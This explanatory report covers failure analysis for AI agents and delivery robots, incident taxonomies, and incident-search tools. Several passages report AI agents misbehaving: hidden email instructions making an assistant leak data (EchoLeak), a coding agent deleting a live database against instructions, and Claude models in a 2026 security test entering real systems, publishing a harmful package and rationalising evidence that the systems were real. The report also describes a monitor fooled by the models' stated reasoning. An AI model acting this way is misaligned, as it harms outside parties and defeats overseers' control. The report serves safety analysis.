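Microsoft (2026) published version 2.0 of its list of agent failures in June, after 12 months of testing agents already in use. The update added seven categories of failure and more advice on preventing them, so an analyst using the first version, from 2025, has a list that Microsoft now considers incomplete. Microsoft updated the list partly because people had quickly adopted open-source agent software. OpenClaw, for example, launched in January 2026 and had gained more than 336,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

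The table by Pan and colleagues is closer to a finished FMEA, although it has no column for effects. It lists typical causes, signs that could reveal the failure, and controls for each of the 12 failure modes. For "unsafe actions", the causes include excessive permissions and a mistaken target, a warning sign is an attempted destructive command, and the controls include human confirmation and a way to undo the action.

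Pan and colleagues also assign each failure mode to one or more of four levels:

1. **Component:** the model, its data or its supporting software fails.
2. **Operational loop:** the agent chooses the wrong tool, skips a check or does not stop.
3. **Conduct:** the agent's actions exceed its authority or break rules on matters such as privacy.
4. **Network and governance:** the connections between agents, or the people overseeing them, let a failure spread.

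The four levels help an analyst look beyond the model, but one event can belong to all of them. The 12 entries mix wrong outputs with the conditions that trigger them, so the analyst has to sort the entries into failure modes and possible causes, as with the vision lists.

### One failure under four schemes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors come from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors are faults in how it handles information, makes decisions or acts. The word "cognitive" describes observable behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind. The paper demonstrates the scheme on EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. It allowed an email with hidden instructions to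 make the assistant leak data.

| Scheme | Where EchoLeak fits |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in outside material |
| Cemri and Pan (MAST) | Probably task derailment or disobeying the task specification |
| Pan and colleagues | An adversarial environment, at levels 2 to 4 |
| Ezell and colleagues | A filter that missed the instructions, a malicious email in the inbox, and a failure to tell the email's commands from the user's |

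The four descriptions are compatible. Microsoft and Pan et al. name the condition that triggered the failure, MAST describes the resulting behaviour, and Ezell et al. group the causes by who could fix them. In an FMEA for the assistant, "reveals confidential data" would be the failure mode, and the hidden instructions would be a possible cause.

One condition can also produce several kinds of behaviour. *LumiMAS* (2025), which monitors teams of agents, links hidden instructions to five MAST failure modes and hallucination to three. An investigator who sees an agent drift from its task therefore cannot tell from the drift alone whether somebody attacked it.

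### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database against repeated instructions. MAST, first published four months earlier, already listed this kind of error as "disobey task specification".

Naming the behaviour does not explain it, however. The list by Ezell and colleagues suggests several possible causes, and each would leave different evidence.

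| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction was no longer in the text the model received. | The model's full input just before the deletion | Repeat the instruction before risky actions. |
| The model received the instruction but put another goal first. | The same input, with the model's reasoning and actions | Train and test the model on conflicting goals. |
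| The agent mistook the live database for a test copy. | The database's name and the messages it returned | Keep the two apart and label them clearly. |

A report that says only that an agent deleted data against instructions is consistent with all three causes. But the deletion shows that the agent had enough access to delete the data. Whatever the cause, the designers could have withheld that access or required a person to approve the deletion. The FMEA can include either safeguard before anyone determines the cause.

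### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's 2026 incidents are a harder test of the lists, because investigators had far more evidence and still changed their diagnosis. The company had asked Claude models to find hidden information on fictional companies' computers. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models entered real organisations' systems.

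Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend.

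In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised this judgment. It now identified two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, which favoured whatever let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. The three incidents it studied closely had the same configuration mistake but differed in how the models responded:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the test because it had the fictional target's name.
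- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, though it usually continued when researchers reran the episode.
- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. It published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

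Anthropic tested whether the incident could be explained by Mythos 5 failing to recognise its environment. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies classified 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as real. The researchers also reran the episode from just before the decision to publish the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the stronger evidence. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same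 thing.

A reminder of which systems were allowed also worked better when it was more recent. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Mistaken belief was therefore at most part of the cause, and the model's own previous steps also seem to have contributed.

### What the earlier lists named

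The 2025 list by Ezell and colleagues covers much of what happened in these tests.

| Finding | Closest entry in the 2025 list |
|---|---|
| The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. | False or outdated information |
| The instructions did not say which systems were allowed. | Lack of task clarity |
| Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was part of the test. | Conclusions based on incorrect assumptions |
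| Mythos 5 explained away signs that the internet was real. | Misinterpretation of information, which fits only partly |
| Anthropic and its testing partner did not notice the open connection. | None |

The last two rows show gaps in the list. "Misinterpretation" suggests a mistake that could favour either stopping or carrying on, whereas Mythos 5's mistakes consistently favoured carrying on. The list also has no heading for the habits of the organisations that build and run an agent. An analyst could add one from older accident methods, which routinely look for failures of supervision.

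Pan and colleagues, writing after the July disclosures, gave tests that escape their limits a separate row, "evaluation-containment failure". Its causes are reduced safeguards, unintended network access and real targets that resemble fictional ones. They place the incidents at all four levels. An engineer working from this row would isolate the test network, a step Anthropic believes would have prevented its incidents. But the bias in the models' reasoning belongs in a different row, so an engineer who addressed only containment would not correct it.

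Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a similar incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so correcting a faulty connection would not have helped.

Anthropic says that the incidents were more severe than earlier ones but not a new kind of misalignment, since it had already reported milder cases of both faults. Although the right failure mode was already on a list, Anthropic had not tested for it in a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted systems.

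The training figures could also have misled an analyst who ranked failure modes by frequency. Only 0.5 per cent of the flagged episodes involved arguing that the setting was not real, yet that argument recurred throughout the most serious incident. In training it had usually been correct, because the websites and applications were simulated.

### What an incident report needs

According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator needs three kinds of information to classify the cause of an agent incident. Each kind helps identify different causes.

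| Information | What it includes | What it helps identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside material, written reasoning, actions and results | All three kinds of cause |
| System records | Model version, settings, training methods and recent changes | Mostly system factors |
| Tool records | What each tool could do, the access it required, its errors and its state before and after | Contextual factors |

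Pan and colleagues recommend that every report give the exact model version, basic facts about the tools, and logs with private details removed. They recommend that developers keep the complete logs in case investigators need them. They would also record permission checks, human interventions, attempts to recover, and the amount of use in task-hours or tool calls, so that analysts could turn a count of incidents into a rate.

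Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone discovers the problem. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally kept its service's inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some business customers had arranged for it to keep none. Anthropic still had the transcripts of its own tests, so it was able to find the fourth test incident in August 2026, about seven months after it happened.

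A model's written reasoning can reveal a false assumption that its actions do not, but it does not reliably explain why the model acted. Anthropic admits that in July it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. One of its automated monitors had a similar weakness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the reasoning, which firmly described everything as simulated, and about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning. It is therefore sensible to establish what an agent did from its commands and their results before reading its explanation.

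To test a suspected cause, investigators also need to rerun the incident with one detail changed. This requires the same model and a close copy of its environment, and outsiders rarely have either. Anthropic was investigating its own products, so it agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

Even with this access, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it did find one probable contributor. Before release, it had left out some training tasks that reward a model for stopping when it cannot legitimately finish. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A hazard list could include the missing tasks as a possible cause, marked "inferred", with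 the comparison as its source.

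## How do the two lists combine in one analysis?

An analyst can combine the lists by taking each hazard from the accident reports and asking which known model errors could produce it. Suppose a company is designing a simpler delivery robot than the one in the Tempe example. It travels along pavements at walking pace and has two defences against hitting people. A camera-based detector stops it when somebody is ahead, and a contact bumper, a pressure-sensitive strip across the front, stops it once it touches something. The company expects a light touch at this speed to do little harm, so its analysis counts a stop at first touch as a success.

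### Two hazards from accident reports

Delivery robots have already hit people. According to a police report that 404 Media obtained, a Starship robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction and ran into a university employee, who fell and was injured. It then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. In Philadelphia, an Uber Eats robot bumped into a woman from behind. When she tried to report it, nobody seemed to know which government agency, if any, logged such complaints, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). An analyst may therefore find cases like hers only in the press. Both cases suggest the hazard "the robot does not stop for a person in its way".

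Other robots have stopped in the wrong place. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a wheelchair user crossing a road found a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. The light turned green for traffic while she was still in the street, and she had to climb the kerb beside the ramp. She describes this in an article excerpted by NCDJ, a disability journalism centre. The robot routinely waited on the ramp before crossing, according to *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). The university paused its tests and resumed them after Starship changed the software, according to *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (Axios).

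Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a similar problem in West Hollywood. A Serve Robotics robot repeatedly moved into the path of a man on a mobility scooter, then stopped, and he ran into it. The company said that software meant to predict people's movements and give way had instead put the robot in his path. Because the robot then sensed someone nearby, it stopped, which the company considers its fail-safe state. The hazard in both cities is that the robot stands where someone needs to pass.

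An analyst who started only from detector errors could easily overlook this hazard. The West Hollywood robot stopped because it had sensed the man, and a list of wrong outputs would not include a correct detection followed by a harmful stop. Reducing one hazard can also increase the other, because a robot that stops more readily will hit fewer people but block more of them.

### Crossing the hazards with the errors

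For its list of model errors, the company takes four of the types that Bolya and colleagues defined for object detectors and restates them for people on a pavement.

| Detector error | Could the robot fail to stop for a person in its way? | Could it stand where someone needs to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| It misses a person. | Yes. Only the bumper is left to stop the robot. | Yes. The robot waits on a ramp because it has not seen anyone coming. |
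| It draws a box in the wrong place. | Yes. The robot treats the person as being beside its path. | Yes. The robot treats a passer-by as being in its path and stops. |
| It mistakes one kind of pedestrian for another. | No. The robot stops for everyone. | No. The robot gives everyone the same room. |
| It reports a person who is not there. | No. The robot stops unnecessarily. | Yes. The robot stops on a ramp because of a shadow. |

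The Pittsburgh robot was on the ramp because it waited there to cross. The table adds a possible cause that the reports lack, a false alarm that stops a robot in the same place. A company that changed only the waiting position would not address false alarms.

Accident reports can also add rows to the table. The AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users* includes a case in which a Serve robot reportedly hit a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026 after failing to detect the glass. All four errors above concern people, so the company needs another row for obstacles.

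A "yes" in the table still needs the conditions under which the error is dangerous, because most individual errors do no harm. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a "hazardous misperception pattern" as a driving situation in which a certain action would be dangerous, paired with the sequences of detection errors that would cause that action. One of its examples is a car waiting to turn left, where missing a nearby oncoming vehicle can cause a crash but missing a distant one may not matter.

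For the delivery robot, the situation might be a person standing in its path, and the errors might be the detector missing that person in every image over the last three metres. At 1.5 metres per second and ten images a second, that is 20 misses in a row. If the detector missed a person in 20 per cent of images, each independently, it would miss all 20 about once in 100 trillion approaches. But if it misses someone because it has not learned what a wheelchair looks like, it may well miss them in every image. The company therefore cannot simply convert a miss rate per image into a rate per encounter, and has to measure whole encounters.

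Salay and colleagues split the crash rate for each pattern into three parts, which one can write as

crashes = how often the situation arises × how often the errors occur in it × how often a crash follows

They then split the error rate again by the conditions that affect perception. They also require an argument that the chosen patterns cover all the dangerous errors in the situation. That argument is hard to make when the errors come from a published list, which may be incomplete.

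### An error that matters more at a traffic light

Mistaking a wheelchair user for someone with a walking frame makes no difference to this robot, but such groups are difficult to tell apart. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of pedestrian. The best detector had a mean average precision of 49.5 out of 100, a score lowered by missed people and badly placed boxes as well as by confusion between categories. The volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use these aids, so the results may differ for people who do.

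The same mistake could be dangerous at a crossing. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes traffic lights that give pedestrians extra time depending on the kind of mobility restriction a detector recognises. People with what it calls a "mobility burden" get at most three extra seconds of green, and people with walking or visual impairments have higher priority. If the detector labelled someone with a walking impairment as an ordinary pedestrian, that person could lose the extra time and still be in the road when the traffic started. At an assumed pace of 0.8 metres per second, a person walks 2.4 metres in three seconds, which is less than the width of a typical traffic lane.

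The consequences of a detector's error depend on what the rest of the system does with the label. A company that moves a detector from a robot to a traffic light therefore has to check each error against each hazard again, even if the detector has not changed.

### Three rows of the FMEA

The company next expands the errors that could cause a hazard into rows of an FMEA table. All three rows below concern the detector.

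| Failure mode | Effect | Possible causes | Means of detection | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person in a wheelchair | The robot drives on until the bumper stops it. If the bumper fails, the robot pushes into the person. | Few training images show wheelchair users. | The bumper registers a contact that the detector did not predict. | Test on wheelchair users separately, and check the bumper against real wheelchairs. |
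| Draws a person's box too far to one side | The robot passes too close and catches a foot or a wheel. | The boxes in the training images leave out footrests. | Compare the box with a distance sensor. | Keep a wider gap around every person. |
| Reports a person who is not there | The robot stops on a kerb ramp and blocks it. | Shadows, reflections or posters of people. | The robot has stood on a mapped ramp for more than five seconds. | Clear the ramp slowly and alert a remote attendant. |

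The company should check every action against both hazards. A wider gap makes the robot less likely to catch somebody's foot, but more likely to stop on a narrow pavement.

An FMEA is less useful for finding failures that occur together. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that such tables consider one faulty component at a time. The table's top row lists the bumper as the remaining protection, and an analyst could easily stop there, satisfied that the robot has a second defence.

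### The fault tree

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) shows how to turn a forward analysis into a fault tree. The researchers used HAZOP to trace a misclassification through an underwater vehicle's navigation software to an unsafe distance between the vehicle and the structures it was inspecting. They then made each chain of events one path in a fault tree.

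The robot's tree has "the robot does not stop for a person in its way" at the top. An OR gate beneath it joins two possibilities: the brakes fail, or both defences fail. An AND gate joins the two defences. The detector fails if it misses the person or places them beside the robot's path. The bumper fails if nothing presses the strip or if its switch is broken. The tree has five minimal cut sets:

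- The brakes fail.
- The detector misses the person, and nothing presses the strip.
- The detector misses the person, and the switch is broken.
- The detector places the person beside the path, and nothing presses the strip.
- The detector places the person beside the path, and the switch is broken.

Only brake failure is enough on its own, so it is the obvious weakness. The next step is to ask whether one circumstance could cause both events in any pair. NASA advises looking for cut sets of similar parts, such as identical valves, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all. That check would not raise concern here, since a neural network and a rubber strip have little in common.

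But both defences could fail for a wheelchair user. Suppose the detector learned mostly from images of people on foot, and the company mounted the strip at the height of a standing person's legs. The detector might miss the wheelchair user, and the wheelchair's footrest could slide under the strip without pressing it. The defences use different technology, but the company designed and tested both for people on foot.

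### What happens in 10,000 encounters

The following invented figures illustrate how much this shared weakness could matter. The company's robots meet 10,000 people a day, and 1 per cent of them use wheelchairs. The detector misses 20 per cent of wheelchair users and 0.3 per cent of everyone else. A miss means that it does not register the person in time for the robot to stop.

| | Wheelchair users | Everyone else | Total |
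|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters a day | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| People the detector misses | 20 | 29.7 | 49.7 |
| Both defences fail, if the bumper independently fails 1% of the time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both defences fail, if the bumper fails for half of the missed wheelchair users | 10 | 0.3 | 10.3 |

If the bumper fails independently of the detector, the two fail together about once every two days. If the bumper fails for half the wheelchair users the detector misses, they fail together about ten times a day, which is about 20 times as often. A person may still avoid injury by moving away or pushing the robot aside, but a wheelchair user may find that harder.

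Kästner notes in *Safety* that analysts can usually rank hazards using rough categories such as "likely" and "very unlikely" instead of exact probabilities. But a twentyfold error could put this hazard in the wrong category.

A shared cause can make a system and its backups fail together. In one of NASA's examples, a system fails only if three identical parts all fail, and each part fails once in 1,000 uses. If the parts fail independently, all three fail once in a billion uses. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together once in 100,000 uses, which is 10,000 times as often. For the robot, the equivalent of that 1 per cent is the share of detector misses in which the bumper also fails, which is about 21 per cent in the invented figures (10.3 ÷ 49.7).

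### Why average error rates mislead

The detector misses 0.5 per cent of people on average, but wheelchair users, who make up 1 per cent of the encounters, account for 40 per cent of the misses.

The average can also give the wrong total. Suppose the bumper fails for half of all wheelchair users, whether or not the detector has missed them, and for 1 per cent of everyone else. A test on a representative mix of people would find that it fails 1.49 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two averages by 10,000 encounters predicts 0.74 double failures a day, although both averages are correct and the true number is 10.3. The difference comes from a term that the multiplication leaves out:

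chance that both fail = *MB* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

*M* and *B* are the average failure rates of the detector and the bumper, and *p* is the share of encounters that involve wheelchair users. The detector's failure rate is *m*₁ for wheelchair users and *m*₂ for everyone else, and the bumper's rates are *b*₁ and *b*₂. The formula assumes that the two defences fail independently within each group. Here the extra term adds 9.56 double failures a day. It would be zero if either defence worked equally well for everyone, even if the other did not.

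A team that judges its work by the average miss rate could therefore choose the wrong improvement.

| Change | Misses a day | Double failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.7 | 10.3 |
| Halve the detector's miss rate for everyone except wheelchair users | 34.9 | 10.1 |
| Halve the detector's miss rate for wheelchair users | 39.7 | 5.3 |
| Make the bumper fail only 1% of the time for wheelchair users too | 49.7 | 0.5 |

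Improving detection of people on foot prevents the most misses but hardly changes the danger. Fixing the bumper removes about 95 per cent of the double failures, though it doesn't change the detector's score.

An ordinary test might not reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 encounters would include about ten wheelchair users, and the detector would have roughly a one in nine chance of finding all ten.

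The 20 per cent miss rate is invented, but there are good reasons to expect uneven detection. Zhang and colleagues found no people with disabilities in the large vision datasets they surveyed in 2021. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) reports finding only one public dataset that had labelled images of wheelchair users, elderly people and children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that pedestrian detectors missed people significantly more often when something hid part of the body, and most often when it hid the hips, knees or ankles. This is only indirect evidence about wheelchair users, whose chairs may partly hide their legs.

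A single miss rate for all wheelchair users could also hide differences within that group, such as between users of manual and powered chairs. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) compares models that label wheelchairs as manual or powered, and every model recognised a smaller share of the powered ones. The test included only 47 images of powered chairs and did not measure whether a detector would find the person.

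The analyst needs both lists to find the robot's weakness. The accident reports identify the hazard and draw attention to wheelchair users. The error classification includes the failure to detect a person, but on its own it gives no reason to examine the bumper. With only the classification, the company could note 20 missed wheelchair users a day and assume that the bumper would stop the robot for nearly all of them. Neither list mentions that a footrest can slide under the strip. The analyst finds this by putting both defences in one tree and asking for whom both could fail.

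### How far to break down a model error

Experts disagree about how much detail the tree should give about the detector. Kästner would stop at "the detector misses the person" and treat it as a basic event. In *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner is also wary of assigning probabilities to such events, because future mistakes may differ from today's in frequency or severity. On this view, even if the 20 and 0.3 per cent had been measured, they would be an unreliable basis for predicting next year's failures.

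Burton (2022) argues for more detail in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, tracing a failure from its cause, such as gaps in the training data, to a weakness in the model that certain inputs expose. The resulting error becomes a safety failure if nothing later in the system compensates for it. Burton's example table for a pedestrian detector matches types of error with causes and with remedies for use during design or operation. For missed pedestrians, the remedies include a balanced training set and comparison with data from other sensors.

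Burton wants to know the types, causes and distribution of errors, mainly because errors cluster, so an average failure rate can mislead. The measured rate would be a good guide to safety if every input were equally likely to cause a failure and the tests sampled enough of them. An isolated miss may do no harm if later software can fill the gap from neighbouring images, but a long run of misses is harder to correct.

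Treating the error as a basic event keeps the analyst from inventing causes and directs attention to safeguards outside the model, such as the bumper or a lower speed. The tree also remains valid when the company retrains the detector. Breaking the error down into causes gives engineers something to test and fix, and can reveal that two defences share a weakness. But the analyst may get the causes wrong, and retraining can change them.

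Finer detail also requires much more testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.3 per cent of wheelchair users, the company would need about 1,000 encounters with them and no misses. If wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of encounters, the company would have to record about 100,000 encounters in ordinary use or recruit wheelchair users for a dedicated trial. If it treated manual and powered chairs separately, it would need about 1,000 encounters with each.

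Under a NASA rule that settles much of the disagreement, analysts break an event down further when they cannot show that it is independent of the other events in the tree. The robot's detector and bumper can both fail because the person uses a wheelchair, so the tree should separate wheelchair users from people on foot. Analysts can do this without knowing why the detector misses wheelchair users. Kästner divides up wrong predictions in an FMEA in a similar way.

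The company can therefore draw the tree twice, once for encounters with wheelchair users and once for encounters with everyone else, with the same events but different failure rates. "The detector misses the person" stays a basic event in both. Suspected causes, such as too few training images of wheelchairs, go in the FMEA, where engineers can test them without making the tree depend on the results.

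## Do tools that search past incidents help people find hazards?

The AI Incident Database has well over a thousand incidents, and aviation and industrial archives are much larger, so no analyst can read them all. Several research groups have therefore built software that picks out the incidents most relevant to a new product. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) notes that such tools often also use a language model to suggest more risks.

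In studies, people who used these tools listed more possible harms, and most of them liked the tools. It is much less clear whether they found more real hazards, because the studies described here did not check the extra harms against what later went wrong. The studies also did not separate the effect of past incidents from that of the language model's suggestions.

### How the software chooses incidents

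The simplest method compares texts by meaning. A language model converts each incident report into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software does the same with a description of the new product and looks for the closest reports. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

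*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to help people who build applications by writing prompts for a language model. Each time someone runs a prompt, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and scores each report for relevance. It treats reports that score below 0.69 as irrelevant, those between 0.69 and 0.75 as remotely relevant, and those above 0.75 as moderately relevant. A symbol shows how many reports fall into the two relevant groups, and a side panel lists up to 30 headlines. A language model then suggests uses of the application, the people each use could affect, and how it could harm them.

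The researchers chose the thresholds using 1,000 prompts written by Google staff. They scored each prompt against its closest report and set the thresholds at the 20th and 70th percentiles of those scores. The paper calls the scores distances, although it appears to treat higher ones as closer matches. If so, about 80 per cent of such prompts will trigger at least a weak alert and 30 per cent a stronger one, regardless of what the applications do. The thresholds sort prompts into groups of a convenient size and are not based on how often similar applications hurt anyone. A prompt can also look riskier simply because journalists write more about its subject.

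Incidents described in similar words can involve different dangers. Wang and colleagues imagine a teacher building a tool that comments on students' essays. Farsight finds articles about AI in education, but most are about students cheating.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, try to make the match more specific. They collected 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and 10,443 products from a website that lists new software. A language model gave each incident and product eight labels, such as its type of technology, where people use it, who uses it and what it produces. The software then scores each pair:

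score = *S*(β₁*m*₁ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β*t* + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if the incident and the product have the same label and 0 otherwise, and *t* is the similarity of their texts. The software fits the weights β and the constant *b* to examples, and *S* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. By default, users see the five incidents with the highest scores.

These labels cover what a product does and some of its surroundings, but not how much energy it could release, so they suit a chatbot better than a delivery robot. After 21 people tried the tool, the researchers added 13 labels for things participants had found missing, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The label for vulnerable groups could have helped the robot company, whose main weakness concerned wheelchair users.

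### Are the chosen incidents relevant?

Users were not enthusiastic about Farsight's incidents. Before building the final version, Wang and colleagues asked ten Google employees to rate the helpfulness of 15 design ideas from 1 to 5.

| Design idea | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Adding and editing uses of the application | 4.2 |
| Uses suggested by a language model | 4.1 |
| Harms suggested by a language model | 3.8 |
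| Related AI incidents | 3.3 |
| A symbol showing the level of risk | 3.3 |
| The latest AI incidents | 2.4 |

In a later study with 42 people, the incident panel again got lower ratings than the tool's other features. Some participants said that the incidents had little to do with their prompts or that the articles took too long to read. For a maths tutor, the panel showed general articles about chatbots that make things up.

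Whether a search result helps also depends on the reader. For software that detects abusive text, Farsight often found an article about bias in programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Some participants quickly saw that an abuse detector could be biased in the same way, while others passed over the article.

Specialists searching a specialised archive may do better. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people who plan hazardous work at US Department of Energy sites. The tool searches 65,107 safety documents from 1990 to 2024 for events related to a work plan. It then lists possible failures with their causes and effects, and checks whether the plan has controls for them.

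Das and colleagues tested six versions of the search on five work plans and judged the results by hand. With the best version, 92 per cent of the top five documents were relevant on average. Searching by the plan's title alone gave 88 per cent, but five plans are too few to show that either version is better.

The best version's top five contained 24 per cent of the documents known to be relevant. The maximum possible for a list of five was about 26 per cent, because there were roughly 19 such documents per plan. The more serious limitation is that a document counted as relevant only if one of the six versions had found it. If all six missed a report of an unusual accident, the test would not count it as a miss.

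Language models did much of the remaining checking. GPT-4 graded 20 HARNESS reports and gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness. Completeness is the closest of its five criteria to a measure of how many hazards were found, and Das and colleagues concluded that the reports covered the major hazards but missed some site-specific ones. However, GPT-4 compared each report with the work plan, not with an expert list of hazards, so even the completeness grade is a rough guide.

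A language model compared incidents chosen by RiskLens with those chosen by a generic alternative, and rated RiskLens's choices better in 86.2 per cent of cases. For products from the following 20 months, the figure was 85.3 per cent. RiskLens was trained to rank incidents using 50,000 pairs that another language model, GPT-4o, had rated for relevance. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of the comparisons against human judgment, but the 86.2 per cent figure mostly measures agreement between language models. The score rose to 91.4 per cent after they added the 13 labels, but they had also changed the judging criteria, so the rise does not show how much the labels helped.

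### Most model cards copy their risks

Developers often describe their models' risks in a model card, a document published with a model that covers its intended uses and limitations. These cards could supplement incidents as a source for a hazard list. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 450,000 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that only 14 per cent, about 64,000, had anything on risks. Of those, 96 per cent had the same text as one of 2,672 cards, so roughly one card in 170 adds risk text of its own.

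Some copying is reasonable. DistilBERT, a smaller language model derived from BERT, has similar biases, and both models' cards mention them. But copied text doesn't show that anyone checked whether the risk applies to the new model. Even if 10,000 cards mention the same risk, all the mentions may come from one developer's observation.

RiskRAG reuses this material more selectively. It searches the 2,672 distinct cards and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database for those closest to the description of a new model. GPT-4o rewrites the risks in a standard form, drops or adapts those that don't fit, and matches the rest to likely uses of the model. The software ranks a risk higher if it affects more of these uses or comes from a real incident. A serious risk may therefore rank low if nobody has noticed and recorded an incident involving it.

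Rao and colleagues tested the search on popular model cards with fairly full risk sections. They gave the software only each model's description and checked whether it could recover the risks on the card. Using the ten most similar cards, it recovered 75 per cent of the listed risks, but only 20 per cent of the risks it retrieved matched one on the card. Many of the others may have been real risks that the developers had left out. The researchers read the results for ten popular models and found most of the extra risks relevant. Even a perfect score would show only that the software can predict what developers already write.

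### Do people list more harms?

A direct test would give reports of past incidents to one group of analysts but not to another, then count the genuine hazards each group found. The Farsight user study comes closest among the studies here.

All 42 participants worked at Google. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then listed harms from software that detects abusive text, using one of three aids: Farsight, a lighter version without its interactive diagram, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with a published list of harm types. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, all participants listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

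| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The two increases were statistically significant. While using the aids, participants ended up with about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide, but these totals included harms that the language model had written and the participant had merely accepted. The results in the table are better evidence because nobody had help with the final task.

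The tools also changed how people searched. Before using Farsight, most participants began with ways the feature could fail, much as in an FMEA. Afterwards, more began with who would use the feature and for what, and more considered people who never use it. This could help an analyst find harms that occur when the software works as intended, such as students using a summariser to avoid reading.

However, the study provides little evidence about whether the additional harms were important. Seven people experienced in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated the harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters per harm. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the aids. But the raters' agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One harm, damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary,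 received likelihood ratings of 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. With so little agreement, the ratings could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

The study also cannot show what the past incidents contributed, because both versions of Farsight combined them with uses and harms suggested by a language model, and the written guide had neither. Given how participants rated the incident panel, the suggestions may well account for most of the effect. Testing Farsight without the panel would have helped to settle this. Participants also did the final task straight after using the tool, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

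RiskRAG's first study measured developers' opinions of its reports. Fifty developers read RiskRAG's report on one model and the ordinary model card for another. Their task was to ask a manager for approval to use a model in hiring. Seventy-four per cent preferred the RiskRAG report. The developers rated it 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, against 3.40 for the card, and 4.08 against 3.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them. Ratings for ease of understanding and relevance to the task did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

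The second study had 115 participants: 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for a media company, read about the models, and could then change their choice. Each person did this twice, once with RiskRAG reports and once with ordinary cards. Three researchers counted the risks in the participants' written explanations. Developers and designers named significantly more risks after reading RiskRAG's reports, but the difference for media professionals was not significant. Between 58 and 70 per cent of each group preferred RiskRAG.

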